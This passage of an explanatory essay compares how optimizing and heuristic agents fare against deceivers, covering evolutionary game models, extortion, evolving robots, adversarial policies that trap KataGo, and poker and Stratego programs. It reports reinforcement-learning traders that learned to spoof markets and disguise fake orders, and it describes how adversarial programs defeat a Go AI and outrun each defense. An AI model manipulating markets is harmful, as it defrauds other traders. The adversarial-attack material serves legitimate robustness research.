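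Gu and colleagues also added a *market maker*, a trader that continually offers both to buy and to sell. When its offers were close together and near the security's value, spoofing did much less damage. This is partly because real asks at low prices increase A(P) in the HBL formula, which raises the estimated chance that a modest bid will trade and offsets the fake rejections in R(P). The market maker also competes with the spoofer to sell. In the most liquid market, the tuned spoofer's best markup was 10 ticks, compared with 140 in the least liquid.

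These spoofers no longer react instantly, so their fake bids sometimes trade. Spoofers that arrived every 50 steps on average earned 13% to 35% more than those that arrived about every 167 steps, with the largest advantage in the most liquid market.

Gu and colleagues gave all three spoofers the fake order and let them choose only the selling price. Other simulated traders have discovered spoofing on their own. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes an experiment in which a reinforcement-learning trader whose only goal was profit learned to spoof, as long as it could place and cancel limit orders. In another experiment, a model that generates orders learned to spoof and to disguise the fake orders as ordinary market making. A defense that skips one known price level would be harder to maintain against a spoofer that keeps learning where to place its orders.

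## Evolutionary models with deceivers

The spoofing simulations found mixtures of traders that can last once everyone has settled on a strategy. Evolutionary models describe how a population might reach such a mixture. Strategies that earn more produce more copies, because their users have more offspring or because other players imitate them. The usual rule is the *replicator equation*:

growth rate of a strategy's share = its average payoff − the population's average payoff

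Players who reason about their opponents may not take over a population, because their advantage may shrink as they spread, or the effort of reasoning may outweigh the gains. They would eventually take over if they always earned 3 and everyone else earned 2.

### Simple players who happen to be right

*Evolution of Smart-n Players* (Stahl 1991, a working paper for an article published in 1993) divides players into "dumb" and "smart". Dumb players always make the same move. Smart-1 players know how common each dumb type is but are uncertain about everyone else, and they choose a move that could be a best reply given that uncertainty. Smart-2 players can also predict the smart-1 players, and so on.

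Smart players never drive out all the dumb ones, at least if smartness has an upper limit. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect, and defecting earns more whatever the other does. Dumb cooperators die out. But a player born to defect earns exactly as much as one who works out that it should defect, so dumb defectors survive. Stahl proves that whenever the population's mix of moves converges, no level of smartness dies out and none takes over. In Stahl's words, "being right is just as good as being smart". If smartness also carries a payoff penalty that grows without limit as the level rises, the highest levels disappear.

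*Evolution of Theories of Mind in Strategic Interactions* (Mohlin, 2009) starts from experiments in which most people reason only one or two steps ahead in unfamiliar games. Level-0 players move at random, level-1 players make the best reply to random moves, and each higher level replies to the mix of levels below it. The model has no penalty for deeper reasoning, yet deeper reasoners often gain nothing. In coordination games, where each player wants to match the other, every level above 0 makes the same choice and gets the same payoff.

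Deeper reasoning helps most in what Mohlin calls "Machiavellian games", where being slightly craftier than the opponent is an advantage. He illustrates them with a 1974 experiment on chimpanzees. One chimpanzee, Belle, knew where the experimenters had hidden food, but Rock, who was dominant, took it whenever she uncovered it. When there was also a single piece about 10 feet from the main pile, Belle led Rock to that piece and ran for the pile while he took it. Rock later began to ignore the single piece and watch Belle instead.

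In one such game, two travelers each claim an amount from 0 to 7. Both receive the lower claim, but the traveler who made it gets a bonus of 1.5 and the other pays a penalty of 1.5. If the claims are equal, each receives that amount. When players can't tell how deeply an opponent reasons, the deepest reasoners take over.

When deeper reasoners can recognize shallower ones, levels 1, 2 and 3 all survive. A level-1 player claims 4, so a level-3 opponent claims 3 and earns 4.5, while the level-1 player earns 1.5. But two level-3 players recognize each other and play the Nash equilibrium, in which both claim 0 and earn nothing. If almost everyone is at level 3, a level-1 player therefore earns 1.5 a game while the others earn close to 0. The published version, *Evolution of theories of mind* (Mohlin, 2012), also finds that lower levels coexist with higher ones under plausible conditions.

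### Games that keep changing

In Stahl's model everyone plays the same game forever, so evolution has time to select the simple players with the right fixed move. Stahl also considers a model with several games. A simple player could have a fixed move for each game, but with M moves and N games there are M^N types of simple player. Three moves and ten games give 59,049 types. Stahl suspects that simple players would still compete successfully if the population contained enough of these types.

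*The Evolution of Strategic Sophistication* (Robalino and Robson, 2016) reaches the opposite result by adding new games faster than naive players can learn them. Players take turns, and each game's possible outcomes come from a growing pool. Each player knows how much it values every outcome, but not how much the others do. Naive players treat each new game as a separate problem, while sophisticated players learn which outcomes others prefer by watching their choices.

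Suppose two players move in turn and each has two possible moves, so the game has four possible outcomes. The first mover decides whether the second mover will choose between A and B or between C and D. A sophisticated first mover who has seen second movers choose A over B in one game and D over C in another knows that its own choice is between A and D. A naive first mover who has never seen this combination of outcomes has to guess.

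A pool of ten outcomes makes 10,000 such games, but only 45 pairs of outcomes to learn about. Adding an eleventh outcome creates 4,641 new games and only ten new pairs. Robalino and Robson prove that when new outcomes arrive at an intermediate rate, sophisticated players who use what they have learned to play the equilibrium take over the population, even if sophistication slightly lowers their payoff in each game and naive players play perfectly from the second time they see a game. If outcomes arrive more slowly, naive players have time to learn each game, and if outcomes arrive too fast, nobody can learn the others' preferences.

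Robalino and Robson's model contains no deception. If there were only one player in each role, the second mover might sometimes choose an outcome it likes less so that the first mover would misjudge its preferences later. Robalino and Robson remove this motive by assuming that players are matched at random from large populations, so one player's choices don't affect what the others learn. Their result therefore supports modeling opponents when opponents' choices reflect their true preferences.

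A deceiver doesn't need such a model itself. Robalino and Robson mention vervet monkeys that were losing a fight and gave the alarm call for a leopard, which sent both sides running. The caller may have understood that the others fear leopards. Or it may have made the call by accident during an earlier fight, escaped, and repeated what worked.

Facing a variety of decision problems doesn't by itself always favor expected-utility maximizers. Galeazzi and Rich (2025), in *The evolution of ambiguous beliefs*, simulated agents facing many randomly generated decision problems and games. Some agents assigned each event a single probability and maximized expected utility. Others assigned a range of probabilities, such as a 50% to 90% chance that a seller would deliver, and chose the action with the best worst-case outcome or the smallest worst-case regret. Agents that used ranges survived, and did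 far better than the maximizers when the games rewarded coordination. The simulations had no deceivers, so they don't test whether considering the worst case protects against lies.

### Deception and preferences that evolve together

Heller and Mohlin (2019), in *Coevolution of Deception and Preferences*, let the ability to deceive evolve. Each player has a cognitive level and a set of preferences. A player acts on its preferences, but its actual payoff determines how many copies it leaves, so it may prefer something that doesn't benefit it. Level 1 has no fitness penalty, and each higher level n has a larger penalty kₙ.

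A match between two players works as follows:

1. If their levels differ, the higher-level player deceives the other with probability q, which depends on both levels.
2. A successful deceiver sees the victim's preferences and can make the victim believe anything about what the deceiver will do.
3. The victim makes its best reply to that false belief, and the deceiver takes advantage of it.
4. If there is no deception, both players see each other's preferences and play a Nash equilibrium.

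A population is stable if no small group of newcomers can earn more than the residents. Heller and Mohlin find that in almost all games, everyone in a stable population is at level 1 and plays the action that gives the highest combined payoff. If the residents played any other action, newcomers could treat them as they treat each other, play the better action among themselves, and spread. Once everyone plays the same action, a higher level only lowers an agent's payoff.

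Such a population exists only if deceiving it doesn't pay. Let g be the most a player can gain by departing from the cooperative action while the other player sticks to it. Let c be the lowest ratio of cost to success against level-1 players:

c = min over n ≥ 2 of kₙ / q(n, 1)

If the game also has a move that punishes the opponent whatever it does, a stable population exists if and only if the cooperative action is the same for both players and g ≤ c.

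Suppose that in a prisoner's dilemma two cooperators earn 3 each, two defectors earn 1 each, and a defector earns 5 against a cooperator, who earns 0. Then g = 5 − 3 = 2. The table shows what a rare deceiver would earn among cooperators if it defects when its deception succeeds and cooperates otherwise.

| Deceiver | Cost | Chance of success | Cost / chance | Net earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 2, cheap | 0.5 | 50% | 1.0 | 3.5 |
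| Level 3, cheap | 1.2 | 80% | 1.5 | 3.4 |
| Level 2, expensive | 1.5 | 50% | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Level 3, expensive | 2.0 | 80% | 2.5 | 2.6 |

If these are the only levels worth considering, c is 1 when deception is easy and 2.5 when it is hard. Cooperation lasts when deception is hard. When it is easy, deceivers earn more than the cooperators' 3, so cooperation breaks down. No population is stable in that case, and Heller and Mohlin conjecture that populations cycle between naive cooperators and mixtures of levels that cooperate less.

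Every player in this model makes a best reply to its beliefs, so the model compares degrees of skill at deceiving and provides little evidence about how optimizers fare against heuristic agents. However, a player whose preferences make one action best in every case comes close to following a fixed rule, because it will choose that action whatever a deceiver makes it believe. Heller and Mohlin use such players to prove that no stable population can earn less on average than a player could guarantee with a single predictable move. In the prisoner's dilemma above, that guarantee is 1, from always defecting.

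The results depend heavily on two assumptions. The first is that victims never learn from earlier lies. Heller and Mohlin defend this by saying that deceivers all tell different stories, so nobody hears enough similar ones to draw conclusions. The second is that players who are not deceived always see each other's preferences, which lets cooperators recognize and punish a defector. If undeceived players sometimes fail to see these preferences, cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma is unstable no matter how much effort deception takes.

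### Deceivers in rock-paper-scissors

Rock-paper-scissors is one of the exceptions in which several levels can coexist. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1. Suppose that higher-level players always deceive lower-level ones and so always beat them, and that players at the same level choose at random. If levels 1 to 4 cost 0, 0.6, 1.3 and 2.2, the population is stable with 30% of players at level 1, 30% at level 2 and 40% at level 3:

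- Level 1 loses to 70% of opponents and nets −0.7.
- Level 2 beats 30%, loses to 40% and pays 0.6, for a net −0.7.
- Level 3 beats 60% and pays 1.3, for a net −0.7.

A level-4 player would beat everyone but net −1.2. Everyone would average 0 if nobody gave up payoff to become a better liar. The deceivers survive here, but they do no better than the players they deceive. The result is also fragile. Heller and Mohlin note that a slight change to the payoffs can leave level 1 as the only level possible in a stable population.

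### Extortion by a fixed rule

A player can also exploit an optimizer without deceiving it. In 2012 the computer scientist William Press and the physicist Freeman Dyson described *extortion* strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. With the payoffs above, one of them cooperates with a probability that depends only on the previous round:

- 11/13 if both players cooperated
- 1/2 if only the extorter cooperated
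- 7/26 if only the opponent cooperated
- 0 if both defected

Whatever the opponent does, this rule forces the long-run averages to satisfy

extorter's average − 1 = 3 × (opponent's average − 1)

The factor of 3 means that the extorter's average payoff exceeds 1, which each player would get if both always defected, by three times as much as its opponent's does. The opponent earns most by always cooperating. The extorter then cooperates in 7/11 of rounds, so the opponent averages 3 × 7/11 = 1.91, while the extorter averages 3 × 7/11 + 5 × 4/11 = 3.73.

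The extorter is a heuristic agent, and an explicit optimizer that takes its rule as given will go along with it, even knowing what the rule is. However, an opponent that expects the extorter to change its rule under pressure may refuse. If the opponent always defects, both players get 1 a round, so the opponent loses 0.91 a round compared with going along, and the extorter loses 2.73.

Extorters do badly when they are common, because they often meet each other. Each must then gain three times as much as the other, which is possible only if both gain nothing, so they earn 1 each. Someone who always cooperates earns 1.91 against an extorter and can therefore spread in a population of extorters. Christoph Adami and Arend Hintze showed in 2013 that this makes extortion evolutionarily unstable. In the same year, Christian Hilbe, Martin Nowak and Karl Sigmund found that in large populations extorters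 can help cooperation get started but don't last. Extorters can do better when two separate populations play each other and one evolves more slowly, as a host does compared with its symbionts. The slower population can in effect commit to extortion while the faster one adapts to it.

### Robots that hide food and cheats that hide cheating

In these models the modeler decides who can deceive and how. But in a 2009 experiment, Sara Mitri, Dario Floreano and Laurent Keller let simulated robots evolve their own use of a signal. Groups of ten robots searched an arena for food that only eight could reach at once. Each robot had a small neural network that converted camera input into wheel movements and switched a blue light on or off. Over 500 generations, the robots that spent the most time at the food left the most copies.

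The robots soon learned to find food while flashing at random. Since they gathered at the food, the light there was brighter, and others learned to follow it. Robots then evolved to flash less near the food. They never stopped flashing there entirely, because as the light became less informative, they benefited less from hiding it.

An earlier experiment by the same group, published in 2007, produced actual deception rather than just the secrecy of flashing less. When unrelated robots competed individually, they evolved to flash away from the food, but in most populations other robots were still attracted to the light. Groups that could signal did worse than groups that couldn't. Both the deceivers and their victims were heuristic agents, so neither side needed to calculate anything. Like the chartists in the spoofed market, the victims followed a rule that relied on the deceiver's signal.

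Luke McNally and Andrew Jackson argued in 2013 that cooperation can make deception worthwhile, because refusing to help known cheats can favor cheats who conceal what they do. Suppose that helping someone takes 1 unit from the helper and gives 3 to the recipient, and that concealing cheating uses up 0.3. Among people who help everyone, a simple cheat gets 3 and a deceiver, who conceals the cheating, gets 2.7. If people instead refuse to help the cheats they recognize, and they recognize 80% of simple cheats but only 20% of deceivers, a simple cheat gets 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 on average and a deceiver gets 0.8 × 3 − 0.3 = 2.1, slightly more than the 2 that honest cooperators get from each other. These numbers are only illustrative, but McNally and Jackson's model has the same logic, and they found support for it in a comparison of deception across primate species.

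### Evolved programs

More recent experiments evolve whole programs. In *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) used a language model to write and modify programs for Core War, a game in which programs share a computer's memory and try to make each other crash. They first evolved a separate program against each of 294 human-written programs. Together, the evolved programs beat or tied with 96.3% of the human-written ones, but each evolved program alone beat or tied with only 27.9% on average.

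They then ran 96 longer contests in which each new program competed against all its predecessors. Over successive rounds, the programs improved against human-written opponents they had never met, and one program beat 80% of those opponents. Such contests can also produce cycles, in which program A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. There were 77% fewer cycles than when each new program faced only the one before it.

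The results from Kumar and colleagues are only indirect evidence on this question, because the study didn't compare optimizers with heuristic agents or test deception. They suggest that a strategy fitted to one opponent can fail badly against the next. Programs from separate contests also came to behave more alike, while their code remained as varied as before. As in the betting market, competition selected for certain behavior without selecting for a particular way of producing it.

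### Costs of thinking and speed of change

These results depend largely on the modeler's choice of the payoff penalty for thinking and the speed at which the game changes. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a larger penalty for deception turned a population with no stable state into one that always cooperates, and neither set of penalties came from data. Robalino and Robson's sophisticated players take over only if new outcomes arrive at the right speed and the penalty for sophistication is small enough. But removing the penalty doesn't guarantee that reasoners win, since Stahl's dumb players and Mohlin's level-1 travelers survive even when their deeper-thinking rivals bear none.

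It isn't clear that optimizers have higher complexity costs than heuristic agents. *Evolutionary Stability of Other-Regarding Preferences Under Complexity Costs* argues that a separate heuristic for each new kind of interaction may cost more in total than one sophisticated strategy that covers them all. If the general strategy costs 5 and each heuristic costs 0.1, the heuristics cost more in total once there are more than 50 kinds of interaction. An optimizer would then do better than a heuristic agent across hundreds of different situations, but worse in a single unchanging market.

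Rivals can also make long deliberation risky by acting first. Hintze, Phillips and Hertwig, in *The Janus face of Darwinian competition* (2015), evolved populations of 1,024 agents that chose between two urns with average values from 1 to 4. Each agent knew the value of its own urn and could sample from the other before deciding. When no rival could take the other urn, the agents evolved to sample repeatedly and earned an average of 3.12 out of a possible 3.33. In the harshest version, two agents sampled each other's urns, and either could end the game by choosing an urn. These agents evolved to decide after a single sample and earned 2.49, about the same as the 2.5 expected from choosing at random. The simulation includes no deception, but an agent that stops after one sample would have no other samples to check a false one against.

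## Go programs against opponents that set traps

The spoofing simulations changed both the information an agent had and how it made decisions. The board game Go comes closer to a controlled test, because the same program can choose moves directly from its learned policy or look ahead as far as its computer allows. Players take turns placing stones on the points of a 19 × 19 grid and try to surround more territory than the opponent. A player captures a connected group of the opponent's stones by filling every empty point next to it. The game ends when both players pass in a row.

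### KataGo's network and search

KataGo, the leading open-source Go program, combines a policy, a value output and a search in the same way as the chess programs described earlier. It learns by self-play, which trains the policy to imitate the moves the search selected and the value output to predict who won.

On KataGo's own turns, the search follows the move with the highest

Q + α × P × √N / (1 + n)

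where Q is the average value of the positions already examined after that move, P is the policy's probability for it, n is the number of those positions, N is the total number examined after all moves, and α sets how much the search explores. On the opponent's turns it follows the move that looks best for the opponent.

Suppose α is 1 and N is 100. A move with Q = 0.6, P = 0.5 and n = 80 scores 0.66, while one with Q = 0.5, P = 0.3 and n = 10 scores 0.77, so the search examines the second move next. A move with P = 0.001 gets a bonus of only 0.01 even if the search has never examined it. KataGo usually plays the move it has examined most.

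Go researchers measure search in *visits*, roughly the number of positions examined per move. At one visit, KataGo plays from its policy and is a heuristic agent. With more visits, it is an explicit optimizer with the same network and the same information about the board.

### Two adversaries that play Go badly

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023), a different team from the one that studied spoofing, trained programs solely to beat KataGo. Each adversary played against frozen versions of KataGo, starting with weak early ones and moving on to stronger ones as it began to win. It learned only from its own moves. It could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see the network's weights.

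The adversaries beat KataGo, which beats professionals, but they are poor Go players and lose to amateurs. A novice on the team beat both of them, and one reached only a novice's ranking after more than 2,300 games online.

The first adversary gets KataGo to pass too early. It secures one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board. KataGo passes as if those stones were lost, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. Under the scoring rules in use, the scattered stones still count, so KataGo gets no points for the territory around them. In 250 games without search, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. KataGo's value output after its last move always gave it a more than 99.5% chance of winning.

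Human players would normally agree to remove such stones, so some people suggested that KataGo was following human custom. Wang and colleagues reply that KataGo had trained on these rules and that they had turned off its optional features for human-style play.

The researchers then added a hard-coded rule that stops KataGo from passing while the outcome can still change. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against this version. A new adversary, trained against the defended KataGo, found a different trap. It lets KataGo surround a small group of its stones, then encircles and captures the ring of KataGo stones around that group. In one game, KataGo could have saved the ring as late as move 188, with moves that a player with a few months' experience might have found.

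### Results with and without search

The early-passing adversary won 99.9% of its games when KataGo played without search. When KataGo used 8 visits, a variant that modeled it as playing straight from its policy won 15.3%, and a variant that simulated its search won 87.8%. The second variant's win rate fell to 8% at 16 visits, and neither variant could exploit KataGo at 32 or more.

Search helped KataGo much less against the cyclic adversary. The adversary won all 1,048 games against the defended version without search, and 95.7% of games when that version used 4,096 visits. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo is already superhuman beyond 128 visits. Against the undefended version, the adversary won 82% of 50 games at one million visits and 72% of 50 at ten million, which takes over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

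KataGo did better overall with a large search than without one. A program that played random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games when undefended KataGo played black without searching. Neither this nor any of the other simple attacks worked well once KataGo used four visits. With the same network, more search helped KataGo against opponents that set traps, though sometimes it helped only slightly and required a lot of computation.

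The early-passing adversary trained only against opponents without search, while the cyclic one trained against opponents using up to 131,072 visits. This difference in training may explain part of the contrast, but probably not all of it. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) trained another cyclic adversary against a later version of KataGo that used at most 1,024 visits, and it still won 56% of games when KataGo used 65,536.

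### Why search repairs one blunder and not the other

The early pass loses in two moves because the game ends when KataGo passes and the adversary passes in reply. When the search reaches the end of a game, it uses the actual result instead of the network's estimate, so even a small search can find that passing loses.

The capture of a ring lies further ahead, and the network's value estimates are wrong for the positions leading up to it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and collapses shortly before the capture, often only one move before. Until the search reaches the capture, it averages estimates that contain the same error, so Q is high for almost every move and the move that would save the ring has no advantage.

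The number of move sequences to search grows quickly with the distance to the capture. If each turn offered three plausible moves, there would be 729 sequences of six moves and 6,561 of eight. In a sample of games where KataGo used less search, its last chance to win came an average of 6.4 moves before the capture. In games where it used ten million visits, the average was 8.4.

More search corrects some of KataGo's mistakes. Wang and colleagues tested ten positions in which KataGo had chosen a losing move at 1,600 visits against an older cyclic adversary. KataGo preferred a winning move in five of them at 50,000 visits and in eight at 500,000. The researchers also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost to the finished adversary at one million visits. KataGo still chose a losing move in all five with a billion visits.

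In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the work by Tseng and colleagues, KataGo's developer said the evaluation is wrong because rings are rare in self-play. The network trains on too few to learn them well, and what it learns about other groups doesn't carry over to rings. In one test, changing the color of a single stone broke a ring without affecting who was winning or which move was best, yet many versions of KataGo evaluated the two boards very differently.

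Cautious play can protect a program that doesn't detect the trap. Partway through training, the adversary began losing more often to an early, much weaker KataGo network playing without search, even while improving against later networks. Wang and colleagues suspect that the weak network made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, as human beginners do, and that some of these happened to save the threatened group.

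### An optimizer with an accurate model

The adversary is also an explicit optimizer. It searches before each move, using KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. KataGo's search treats its opponent as a player like KataGo, which is a bad model of this adversary. So the main result is that an optimizer with a good model of its opponent beats one with a bad model, as in the market with a liar.

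A better model of its opponent helped the adversary more than a deeper search. Raising its own visits above 600 brought no improvement. But in five games that it lost to KataGo at one million visits, it made a mistake in a winning position because it modeled KataGo as playing without search. When it simulated KataGo with 10 visits, it found the right move in two of those positions. With 100,000 simulated visits, it found the right move in all five.

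The adversary needed extensive optimization to find the trap, but others can use it without repeating that work. A Go expert on the team learned it from the adversary's games and beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in 14 of 15 games. The expert also won after giving the bot nine extra stones at the start, normally an overwhelming advantage. By contrast, Shin Jinseo, the world's strongest professional, received a handicap of two stones and extra time when he played KataGo in 2026, according to Go Magic's *Shin Jinseo vs KataGo* (2026).

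### Whether a trap on an open board is deception

The adversary's moves fit the definition of deception as moves made to give an opponent false beliefs, at least if KataGo's value estimate counts as a belief. This is true even though nothing on a Go board is hidden and the adversary makes no claims. Training rewarded the adversary only for winning, but it won by making KataGo's estimate wrong, so training kept the moves that did this.

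The trap still differs from a forged certificate or a fake order because KataGo has all the information it needs to evaluate the board correctly, whereas a collector can't tell from a forged certificate alone that the coin is fake. The early-passing adversary's much smaller network evaluated the board accurately. Near the end of its games, it estimated its chance of winning at 98.6% on average, and the adversary won 98.8% of them.

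This also limits the available defenses. A Go program can't ignore part of the board the way a trader can ignore the price level where fake orders usually sit, so it needs a better evaluation, a longer search or safer habits. The Go results therefore provide evidence about how an agent decides, but little about which outside sources it should trust.

### Three defenses and the attacks that followed

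From December 2022, KataGo's developer started 0.08% of its self-play games from positions in which a cyclic trap was under way. The original adversary soon won almost no games. After further training against the improved KataGo, the adversary won 47% of games at 4,096 visits.

Tseng and colleagues tested later versions of this defense and two others. For the second, they alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. For the third, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network, which combines information from small patches of the board, with a transformer, which can relate distant points directly. The table shows how often adversaries won.

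| Defense | Earlier adversary | New adversary |
|---|---|---|
| Training on selected positions (May 2024 version) | 3% at 4,096 visits | 75% at 4,096 visits, 56% at 65,536 |
| Nine rounds of attack and defense | About 3% at 300 visits | 59% at 4,096 visits, 42% at 65,536 |
| Transformer network | 2.5% at 512 visits | 78% at 65,536 visits |

Each defense worked against an old attack but failed against a new one. All the new attacks in the table again used rings. The new adversary in the first row took only 9% as much computing as the KataGo version it beat, including its earlier training. The second defense also seems to have weakened KataGo's ordinary play, since the final version lost 66% of its games to the version the process started from.

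Search remained useful against some of the new attacks. One adversary got KataGo to give away two stones to set up a recapture of one, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbade the recapture. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits but did much worse against larger searches. KataGo's developer describes the weakness as a blind spot only two or three moves deep, which makes it easier for search to fix than a cyclic trap. Depth probably matters more than whether the trap uses a ring of stones, because another adversary that used rings won 81% at 512 visits and only 4% at 4,096.

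These tests favor the attacker, because KataGo stays frozen while the adversary trains against it. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing as defending against them once they were known. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a program might do better if it kept updating while adversaries looked for weaknesses, or if researchers found more efficient ways to generate many different attacks for it to train on.

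Newer networks have reduced the original weakness. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes a network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. In a test based on 24 of the original cyclic adversary's games, the attack succeeded 23.91% of the time against this mixed network and 70.44% of the time against a purely convolutional one. The mixed network was also the stronger player. But the defenses in the table also looked good against old adversaries, so this result may not hold against new ones.

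KataGo's developers released the first official version with transformer support in July 2026 and began moving self-play to transformers in August. Their release notes describe the new networks as stronger and more efficient than all earlier ones. But greater strength didn't protect earlier versions, and the transformer that Tseng and colleagues trained lost to a cyclic attack, so neither the added strength nor the new architecture is a good reason to expect these networks to withstand an adversary trained against them.

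## Poker, Stratego and repeated rock-paper-scissors

In poker and the board game Stratego, unlike in Go, players hide their cards or the ranks of their pieces, and skilled players routinely mislead their opponents. An agent can try to work out when its opponent is bluffing, or it can use a strategy that is safe whether or not the opponent bluffs.

### A poker game with one bet

*Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (Ganzfried and Sun, 2016) uses a small poker game, simplified here to a single bet size. Two players each put $1 into the pot. The bettor gets a king or a jack with equal chance, and the caller always gets a queen. The bettor can bet $2 or check (not bet). After a check, the higher card wins the pot. After a bet, the caller can fold and give up the pot, or call by adding $2, in which case the higher card wins all the money.

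The bettor should always bet a king, because the caller might pay to see it. With a jack, checking loses $1, while a bluff wins $1 if the caller folds and loses $3 if the caller calls. If the caller calls half the time, a bluff averages ½ × 1 − ½ × 3 = −$1, the same as checking. Betting a king averages ½ × 1 + ½ × 3 = $2. Over both cards, the bettor averages ½ × 2 − ½ × 1 = $0.50 a hand, no matter how often it bluffs.

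A player that calls half the time therefore needs no belief about whether this opponent is bluffing. It loses $0.50 a hand on average, which is the value of the game, and no bettor can make it lose more. The equilibrium bettor bluffs with half its jacks, so a third of its bets are bluffs. Since the caller risks $2 to win $4, calling and folding are then equally good.

The table gives the caller's average result per hand.

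| Caller's policy | Bettor never bluffs | Bettor bluffs with half its jacks | Bettor always bluffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always folds | $0 | −$0.50 | −$1 |
| Calls half the time | −$0.50 | −$0.50 | −$0.50 |
| Always calls | −$1 | −$0.50 | $0 |

A caller who knows the bettor's habit can earn $0.50 more than the equilibrium caller, but one who believes the opposite earns $0.50 less. The equilibrium caller calls at random half the time, a fixed rule that a heuristic agent can follow perfectly. Someone has to calculate the right frequency, but they can do it before the game.

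### Poker programs

The usual method for finding such frequencies is *counterfactual regret minimization*. A program plays against itself many times. For each action at each decision point, it keeps a running total of how much more that action would have earned than the program's actual play. It then chooses actions in proportion to their positive totals. If the caller's totals are 6 for calling and 2 for folding, it calls 75% of the time in the next round. The frequencies can swing widely from round to round, but in two-player games where one side's gain is the other's loss, their average approaches a Nash equilibrium.

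In 2015 a team led by Michael Bowling used a version of this method to solve two-player limit hold'em almost exactly, but the program has to store totals for every decision point. The largest games solved this way have about 10¹⁴ decision points, according to *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022). No-limit hold'em, in which players choose their bet sizes, is far larger.

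Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm's Libratus calculated a rough strategy for a simplified version of poker in advance, then calculated a more detailed strategy for the rest of each hand during play. In January 2017 it beat four professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player no-limit hold'em.

Search is harder in poker than in chess because a program can't analyze only the cards it holds. How often it should bluff with a jack depends on what it would have done with a king, so it has to consider every hand that either player could hold (1,326 in hold'em). *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) describes another problem. If the program recalculates its strategy partway through a hand and takes the earlier play as given, the new strategy may contain mistakes that an opponent could have exploited only by playing differently earlier. The standard remedy is to begin the recalculation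 by giving the simulated opponent the option of having played differently.

Brown and Sandholm's Pluribus (2019) extended the approach to six players. It searched only a few steps ahead and assumed each player could then choose among several strategies for the rest of the hand. Pluribus beat professionals, although it had no theoretical guarantee of doing so. Ganzfried and Sun point out that with more than two players, an equilibrium strategy has no guaranteed result if the others aren't playing the same equilibrium.

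Both programs calculate during play, but they assume a capable opponent instead of estimating how often the one at the table bluffs. Someone who bluffs wildly all evening gives them no false estimate to act on. (Libratus did note which bet sizes its opponents used most, and refined its strategy for those overnight.)

### Stratego without search

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces on a 10 × 10 board. When one piece moves onto another, both players see the two ranks and the weaker piece leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the opponent's Flag. Each side has more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so a program can't enumerate them all as it can with poker hands.

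DeepMind's DeepNash (2022) plays from a learned policy, without search and without a model of its particular opponent. It learned by self-play, which is unstable in games with hidden information. In matching pennies, for example, one copy learns to show heads, the other adjusts to exploit that, the first adjusts in turn, and they may circle forever. Perolat and colleagues prevented this by adding two terms to the payoff:

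reward = payoff − η ln(π(a) / π_ref(a)) + η ln(π′(a′) / π′_ref(a′))

Here π(a) is the probability with which the player chose action a, π_ref(a) is its probability under a reference policy, and the marked symbols are the same quantities for the opponent. If η is 0.2 and the reference policy shows heads half the time, a player who shows heads 90% of the time loses 0.2 × ln(0.9 / 0.5) ≈ 0.12 each time it shows heads. With this penalty, the two copies settle on stable policies, which become the new reference, and training starts again. In theory, repeating this leads to a Nash equilibrium.

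DeepNash learned to bluff, although training rewarded it only for winning. In one game it chased an opponent's 8 with an unrevealed Scout, a weak piece of rank 2, as if the Scout were a 10. The opponent attacked the Scout with its Spy, which can capture a 10, and lost the Spy. In another game DeepNash moved its real 10 so openly that the opponent took it for a weaker piece, attacked it with an 8 and lost the 8. DeepNash also learned to value hidden information. In a game where it was behind by two strong pieces but had revealed none of its own, it estimated its chance of winning at about 70%, and it won.

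In April 2022 DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked games on the Gravon website, which put it third in the site's rankings. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) gives reasons to discount this record. Most strong players had left Gravon by then, and the opponents didn't know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy, so they had no reason to look for weaknesses. At the 2023 world championship DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost nine, including games against most of the highest-ranked players who tried it.

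### Adding search

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, a Stratego program that combines a learned policy with look-ahead calculation during play (*test-time search*). They tested it against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion. Niemeijer knew that Ataraxos wouldn't adapt to him, and he had three weeks to look for weaknesses. Ataraxos won 15 of the 20 games, drew four and lost one.

To choose a move, Ataraxos works as follows:

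1. A network trained on self-play games guesses the opponent's hidden pieces, many times over.
2. For each candidate move, the program plays on from these guesses for up to 40 moves, using its own policy for both sides.
3. It averages the estimated values of the positions it reaches.
4. It raises the probability of the moves that did well, but limits how far it departs from the learned policy.
5. It picks a move at random with the new probabilities.

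Sokota and colleagues removed or weakened parts of this process to see what each contributes.

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Learned policy, no search | 2,095 |
| Full search | 2,218 |
| Shorter search (10 moves ahead, 200 playouts instead of 1,000) | 2,169 |
| Full search, guessing pieces as if the opponent moved at random | 2,148 |
| Full search, no tie to the learned policy | 1,733 |

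A lead of 123 Elo points corresponds to an expected score of about 67%. More than half of that lead depends on good guesses about the hidden pieces, though the margins of error are around 40 Elo points. Even with poor guesses, the search was somewhat better than no search.

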